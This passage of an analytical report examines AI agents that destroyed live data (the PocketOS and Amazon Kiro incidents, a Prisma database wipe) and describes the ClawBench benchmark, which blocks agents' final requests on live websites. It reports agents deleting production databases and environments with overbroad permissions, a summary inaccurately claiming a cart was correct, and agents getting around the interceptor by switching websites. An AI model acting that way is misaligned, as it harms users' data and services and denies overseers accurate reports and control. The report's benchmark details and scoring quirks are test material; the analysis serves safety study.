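Reports usually say that the agent mistook the live database for a test one. They may be right, but the command is equally consistent with the agent knowing that the database was live and not knowing, or not remembering, that Prisma erases the database named in that field. In that case, the agent would have believed it was running a preview. A gate that sorts actions by name would probably let a comparison through as well.

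Prisma's documentation warned against entering the same address in both fields. In Prisma's own account, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) acknowledges that the wipe happens without a prompt and that hosted services such as Supabase often require the developer to set up the shadow database by hand. Prisma 8 plans migrations without a shadow database. It also won't run a migration on a database that isn't at the migration's exact starting point, which would stop many commands sent to the wrong address. Madden is advertising a product, but removing the shadow database field does prevent this particular accident.

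### Kiro and the environment it built again

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a summary of the report in The Standard. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* attributes the story to four people familiar with the matter.

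Amazon disputes this account and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company says the incident briefly interrupted one service, which shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption.

A misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion as a repair. Gizmodo reports that two people must normally approve Kiro's changes, but that the engineer in this case had broader permissions. The Decoder reports that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incident.

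These reports don't mention a test setting, and the reported loss was time rather than data. A tester can delete a sandbox and rebuild it with almost no disruption, since nobody is waiting for it and some systems restore a whole machine in under a second. In this case, if the Financial Times is right, people went without the service for 13 hours, even though the rebuild was part of the plan.

### Which of these look like a habit of resetting

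The four cases have different causes, and most have more than one:

| Case | Scale | Permissions | Wrong idea of the environment | Deleting to start afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Probably the main cause | Could move mail, though it only had to suggest | No | No, clearing out old mail was the job |
| PocketOS | No | A token for domains could delete databases | Yes, by the agent's later account | Probably |
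| Claude Opus 5 | No | Full access to the live database | Yes, or a misunderstood setting | Done automatically by Prisma |
| Kiro | None reported | Broader than intended | None reported | Yes, by the Financial Times' account |

Permissions are the only cause that appears in every row. Read-only access would have protected Yue's mail and the developer's tables, and a token restricted to staging should have protected PocketOS. Requiring two approvals in Kiro's case would at least have given someone a chance to object. These conclusions don't depend on why the agents acted as they did, which is the hardest part to establish.

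Scale is a separate issue from whether an environment can be reset. An agent trained only on live mailboxes could lose an instruction in the same way if those mailboxes were all small.

The last two columns resemble what episodic training might teach. In a sandbox, the environment is always disposable, and wiping it is often the quickest way to fix a fault. The PocketOS case fits best, because the agent was in a staging environment, where deleting a volume might have been a reasonable repair, and it assumed that the effects would stay there. A user's *Critical Bug Report* on Google's coding tool Antigravity describes a similar case with another company's model. An agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped the user's whole Supabase database while trying to reset an administrator's password.

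An agent could also have picked this up outside training with resets, because engineers delete and rebuild faulty environments too, and language models learn from what engineers write. Madden admits that older versions of Prisma suggested a full reset whenever the database got into a state they couldn't manage. Other tools block a dangerous command and then name the option that overrides the block. Madden links one such option to a case in which an agent deleted 87 tables because a settings file pointed to the live database. An agent could do this just by following the instructions in an error message, without having learned the habit in training.

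The agents' own explanations don't settle the matter either. Crane presents the PocketOS agent's statement as a confession, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, in reply to an angry question, when it could see the rules it had broken. A model can fluently describe making a guess whether or not it made one. What the agent wrote just before the deletion request would be better evidence, but Crane didn't publish that. Even then, Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests caution about inferring a model's beliefs from what it writes.

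The habit would be fairly easy to test for directly. A tester could give an agent the same fault in two copies of a system, one labelled as staging and the other as live with customers using it, and count how often the agent deletes and rebuilds in each. If it does so equally often in both, better permissions would only hide the problem. If it does so only in staging, the concern is that it might mistake a live system for staging.

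### Why nobody can work out a rate from these reports

To estimate how often agents destroy live data, one would need to know how many losses there were and how many sessions could have led to one. Public reports give neither. If $R$ losses become public, a share $q$ of all losses becomes public, and agents run $N$ sessions with access to live data, the rate per session is

$$\frac{R}{qN}$$

For example, four public losses in ten million sessions would mean a loss rate of one in 2.5 million if every loss becomes public, or one in 25,000 if only 1% do. Both values of $q$ and the ten million sessions are guesses.

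Which incidents become public depends heavily on who was involved. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue's post got close to 10 million views and came up on the main stage of a large technology conference. It drew that attention because of Yue's job, not the size of the loss. If a dentist's agent had moved hundreds of emails to the trash, hardly anyone would have read about it, and the dentist might have restored them and told nobody.

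This selection also affects incident databases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects cases automatically from news reports. The AI-generated summary in its entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, presents the emails as lost data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which is based on a single press report, describes only an attempt to delete them. Neither entry mentions the trash folder. A count of data-loss cases could therefore differ between the two databases, and neither count would show how much data was permanently lost.

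Comparisons between models are also unreliable. The developer who lost the 22 tables said that two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, had never wiped the database, but this was one accident on one project, and the developer may have given the new agent more freedom. A widely used model will also appear in more reports than a rarely used one with the same failure rate. People delete live databases by mistake too, but there is no comparable figure for them, so it is hard to confirm or dismiss Amazon's point that an engineer could have done the same by hand.

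The reports are good evidence that these failures happen with capable models and experienced users, and the better ones show which protection was missing. Hosting companies have much better data for estimating how often the failures happen. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions arrive through its API and how many of those the customer reverses. A reversal is only a rough sign of a mistake, and Railway may not always be able to tell an agent from a script, but the count would include customers who reversed a deletion and never posted about it.

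## Testing on live websites while stopping the final request

A tester can look for destructive mistakes before they take effect by letting an agent use a live website and blocking its final request. Hosting companies can count such mistakes only after agents have made them. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents this way on 153 everyday tasks, including purchases, appointments and job applications, across 144 live websites. Its software monitors the browser's traffic and is meant to block only the request that would place the order or send the form. The agent has to deal with real stock, logins and bot checks, which resettable copies of websites and developers' test modes mostly leave out.

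### How the interception works

1. A person completes the task in a recorded browser and identifies the final request by its address, its type and the data it must contain.
2. The agent gets the task, an invented user's details, a disposable mailbox and a payment card that doesn't work.
3. While the agent works, the software compares every outgoing request with the description from step 1 and lets the others through.
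4. When a request matches, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the website.
5. A language model acting as judge compares the agent's run with the person's and passes or fails it.

In the human runs, the software blocked every final request it was supposed to block and didn't block any ordinary page loads. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that they could not make safe by blocking a single request, such as some real payments and changes to account settings.

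The leaderboards that followed the paper score each run in two stages. A program first checks whether a request matched the description. If one did, the run counts as "intercepted", and a language model then checks whether the data in that request matches what the user asked for. A run earns the "reward" only if it passes both checks. The *ClawBench Leaderboard* from NAIL Group, which created the benchmark, ranks agents by reward. TIGER-Lab's copy of the leaderboard, *ClawBench*, ranks them by interception, so an agent that submits the wrong data can place above one that stops when it is unsure.

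### A hotel booking, up to the last click

Suppose the task is to book a double room in Paris for three nights with free cancellation. On an imaginary booking site, the run might go like this:

| What the agent does | Does the request reach the site? | What remains after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for rooms | Yes | Nothing of importance |
| Creates an account | Yes | An account for a person who doesn't exist |
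| Selects a room | Yes | A hold on the room, perhaps for 15 minutes |
| Presses "Reserve" | No | A copy of the request, for the testers |

The blocked request contains the room type, dates, guest's name, price and rate, which is "non-refundable". The run passes the first stage because the agent sent the right kind of request, and fails the second because the agent chose the wrong rate. The agent's summary might have described the room as free to cancel. In a real run on the food delivery site DoorDash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that both items in its cart were correct, but its final request could not have placed an order because it lacked the cart's ID.

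A judge that has the exact data can still reach the wrong verdict. In a task on the Make-A-Wish charity's website, an agent gave a phone number that was not in the user's details. The judge mentioned this in its explanation and still passed the run.

The test also ends before the hotel can respond. The room might have just sold out, or the bank might have required a security code. The tester doesn't find out how the agent would have handled either problem, or whether it would have noticed the wrong rate on the confirmation page and tried to correct it. The test doesn't show whether the agent would have booked twice, either. A blocked request can look to the agent like a lost reply, and lost replies sometimes led to duplicates in Li's tests. But intercepting the request ends a ClawBench run, so the testers may never see a second click.

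### Scores on the two task sets

Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models in the paper, passing 51 of the 153 tasks, or 33.3%. Qwen 3.5 passed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks. According to the software's download page, NAIL Group's *ClawBench*, 33.3% was still the top score on this task set in May 2026.

The judge was itself Sonnet 4.6, so Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with a human reviewer's. The two agreed on 93% of Sonnet's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's. The second figure is worse than it sounds. The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23. If they both passed $k$ runs, then

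$$10 + 13 - 2k = 23$$

so $k$ is zero. They agreed that GPT-5.4 rarely succeeded, but not on a single case in which it did.

A second set has 130 newer tasks. NAIL Group published these standings on 11 May 2026:

| Model | Harness | Runs with an intercepted request | Runs that also had the right data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Hermes | 63 | 24 (18.5%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hermes | 57 | 13 (10.0%) |
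| Owl Alpha | Hermes | 19 | 6 (4.6%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Hermes | 4 | 2 (1.5%) |
| GLM-5.1 | OpenClaw | 0 | 0 |
| Laguna M.1 | Hermes | 0 | 0 |

TIGER-Lab lists the top result under both Owl Alpha and OpenClaw, with identical figures. This is probably a labelling mistake, because NAIL Group's list has a separate, lower result for Owl Alpha. All of these models are now out of date, and current ones would probably do better.

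For live services, the gap between the last two columns matters more than the ranking. The top two agents sent 120 final requests, and the judge accepted the data in only 37. Without the interceptor, the other 83 could have become wrong orders, bookings or applications, though some would have failed on the website and the judge may have been wrong about others.

The two task sets can't be compared directly, because the paper's judge could pass a run in which the software had intercepted no request. The eight models passed 215 runs in total, but the software intercepted a request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs. At least 104 of the passes therefore had no intercepted request and would earn no reward under the newer rules.

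### Why the low scores don't measure irreversibility

Zhang and colleagues point out that models score far lower on ClawBench than in their published results on sandbox benchmarks such as OSWorld and WebArena. The last click in ClawBench is meant to have no more effect than a click in a sandbox, so this gap doesn't show that agents do worse when their actions have lasting effects. Irreversibility could affect the scores only if the agent believes that the action is real.

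The tasks, websites and harnesses also differ between these benchmarks. Scores vary widely even among tests that don't use live websites. GPT-5.4, for instance, did far better on Microsoft's benchmark than in LegacyWorld. The harness alone can make a large difference, as it did for GLM-5.1 with Hermes and OpenClaw.

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet's failed runs, some of which had more than one fault:

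- Bot detection blocked the agent in eight.
- The agent stopped before the final submission in seven.
- It got stuck at a login or sign-up page in five.
- It chose the wrong version of a product in four.
- It repeated the same actions without progress in three.
- It made up information in two.

Only the second of these could plausibly reflect caution about a final act. The paper describes "last-mile hesitation" because many failed runs reached the confirmation page and went no further. Its main example illustrates this poorly. Sonnet had put a cleanser and a serum in its cart at the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, and the recording ends while it is typing the street address. By then, the interceptor had reacted to a preliminary request in which the address was still blank. If that ended the run, the test software cut the agent off, and the agent may not have hesitated.

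The instructions also make caution hard to measure. They give the agent full authority to act for the user and forbid it to ask for confirmation. An agent that asks before buying something therefore fails, even though OpenAI trains its models to ask. This may explain part of GPT-5.4's low score. The model ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and Zhang and colleagues name safety refusals as one cause of failure across the models.

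Testers could use interception to test directly whether agents are more careful when an action is final. They could remove the ban on asking, show half of the agents a refundable rate and the other half a non-refundable one, and count how often each group stops to check. Since the software would block every booking, they could repeat the non-refundable version hundreds of times without paying for a room.

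### Requests that the software let through

The agents sent 177,687 other requests of the types that can change data on a server, or about 145 per run. Zhang and colleagues classified almost 99% of these as advertising trackers, bot checks and requests that only fetched information. WebOperator's rule would therefore raise constant false alarms on live sites unless it ignored such traffic, because it treats every request of a type that can change data as a sign of a destructive action.

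Of the rest, roughly 1,200 involved logging in or signing up, and about 350 changed a cart or similar temporary data. Another 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment". Zhang and colleagues inspected these and found none that completed an irreversible action. This makes accidental orders seem unlikely, but it doesn't account for smaller effects. The new accounts still exist unless somebody has deleted them, and a customer might have found a ticket or room unavailable because an agent was holding it.

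An agent can also get past the interceptor by switching to another website, because the interceptor blocks only one particular request. Some agents went from Uber Eats to DoorDash or SkipTheDishes when they got stuck. In another run, the agent moved from a rental application on Zillow to a contact message on viewit.ca. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the message went out, but an interceptor set to block Zillow's final request would not have stopped it. Blocking every unapproved website would prevent this, but it would also block some websites that the task needs.

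For at least 16 tasks, mostly purchases, the published description of the final request is a placeholder that matches no request. One of these tasks is a hotel booking on Booking.com. The paper's runs may have used other descriptions, but with the placeholder, the test relies on the payment card being refused. The scoring rules let an agent pass by trying to pay with a card that fails, or by completing every step before a phone check. A refused card protects less well than a blocked request, because some hotels take a reservation first and charge the guest on arrival.

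### Letting some actions go through

A tester has to let at least some final requests through to see how a service responds to them. The easiest way is to control both the sending and receiving accounts. For example, an agent can send real emails from one of the tester's accounts to another at a different provider, which shows whether they arrive, land in spam or can be recalled. The tester already knows what the emails say, so this doesn't show how a stranger would react to a confusing or unwanted message.

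People who agree to take part can supply some of those reactions, and a spending limit keeps their losses small. In Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell the employees' belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Colleagues who have volunteered for an experiment are probably more forgiving than a hotel or an online shop. A spending limit also doesn't stop an agent from disclosing private information in an email.

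Measuring how often an agent makes a rare mistake requires many real actions. If a tester lets 300 bookings go through and finds no serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the same calculation as for Yue's toy inbox. If each booking costs €150 and 5% turn out not to be refundable, the trial costs $300 \times 0.05 \times 150$, or €2,250. Hotels would also hold rooms for guests who were never going to come, so the tester should get the hotels' agreement first. Intercepting most of the bookings and completing only a small sample would lose less money and hold fewer rooms. The tester could use the intercepted bookings to measure how often the agent sends the wrong data, and the completed ones to see how it handles the response.

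In a staged release, the operator gives a new agent to a small share of customers and expands only if little goes wrong. This tests everything that interception misses, but the agent's mistakes affect real customers. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 bookings a day and gets the date wrong in one of every 500. If customers notice only when they travel, 30 days later on average, there will be about 60 wrong bookings by the time complaints become common. An operator who expanded after a week without complaints would have almost no evidence that it was safe to do so. Comparing each confirmation with the customer's request on the same day would find the errors much sooner, while many of the bookings could still be cancelled for free.

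All of these trials need limits that the agent can't cross by itself, as the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's cyber exercise showed. An agent has less reason to take such actions in ordinary shopping tasks, but a written instruction would be just as weak a barrier there.

### What Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows

Some tests of this kind fall under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, which lets companies test certain AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had widened it. The same regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so companies can use the testing rules before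 those requirements apply.

Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, including those used in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024). Since the amendment, it also covers AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests for another group, which now includes machinery.

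An agent that books hotels or tidies a mailbox would not normally be high-risk, so its developer wouldn't need approval under Article 60. Contract, consumer and data protection law would still apply. Article 60 would cover an agent that a hotel uses to choose between job applicants.

The current text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, sets these conditions among others:

- The national authority has approved a testing plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out.
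- The test lasts no longer than six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- The people who take part have given informed consent, with an exception for some police uses, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- Qualified people oversee the test.
- The system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded".

The company remains liable for any damage. Before people consent, the company must explain the test's purpose and any inconvenience it may cause them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*.

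Article 60 doesn't define "effectively reversed". If the hotel's agent wrongly rejects an applicant, a manager can put the applicant back on the list the same day. Three weeks later, the hotel may have hired someone else, and changing the record won't give the applicant the job. The safest reading is that a person must check each decision before anyone acts on it. The company could meet the reversal condition by holding the agent's rejection emails until a manager has read them, much as ClawBench holds back the final request.
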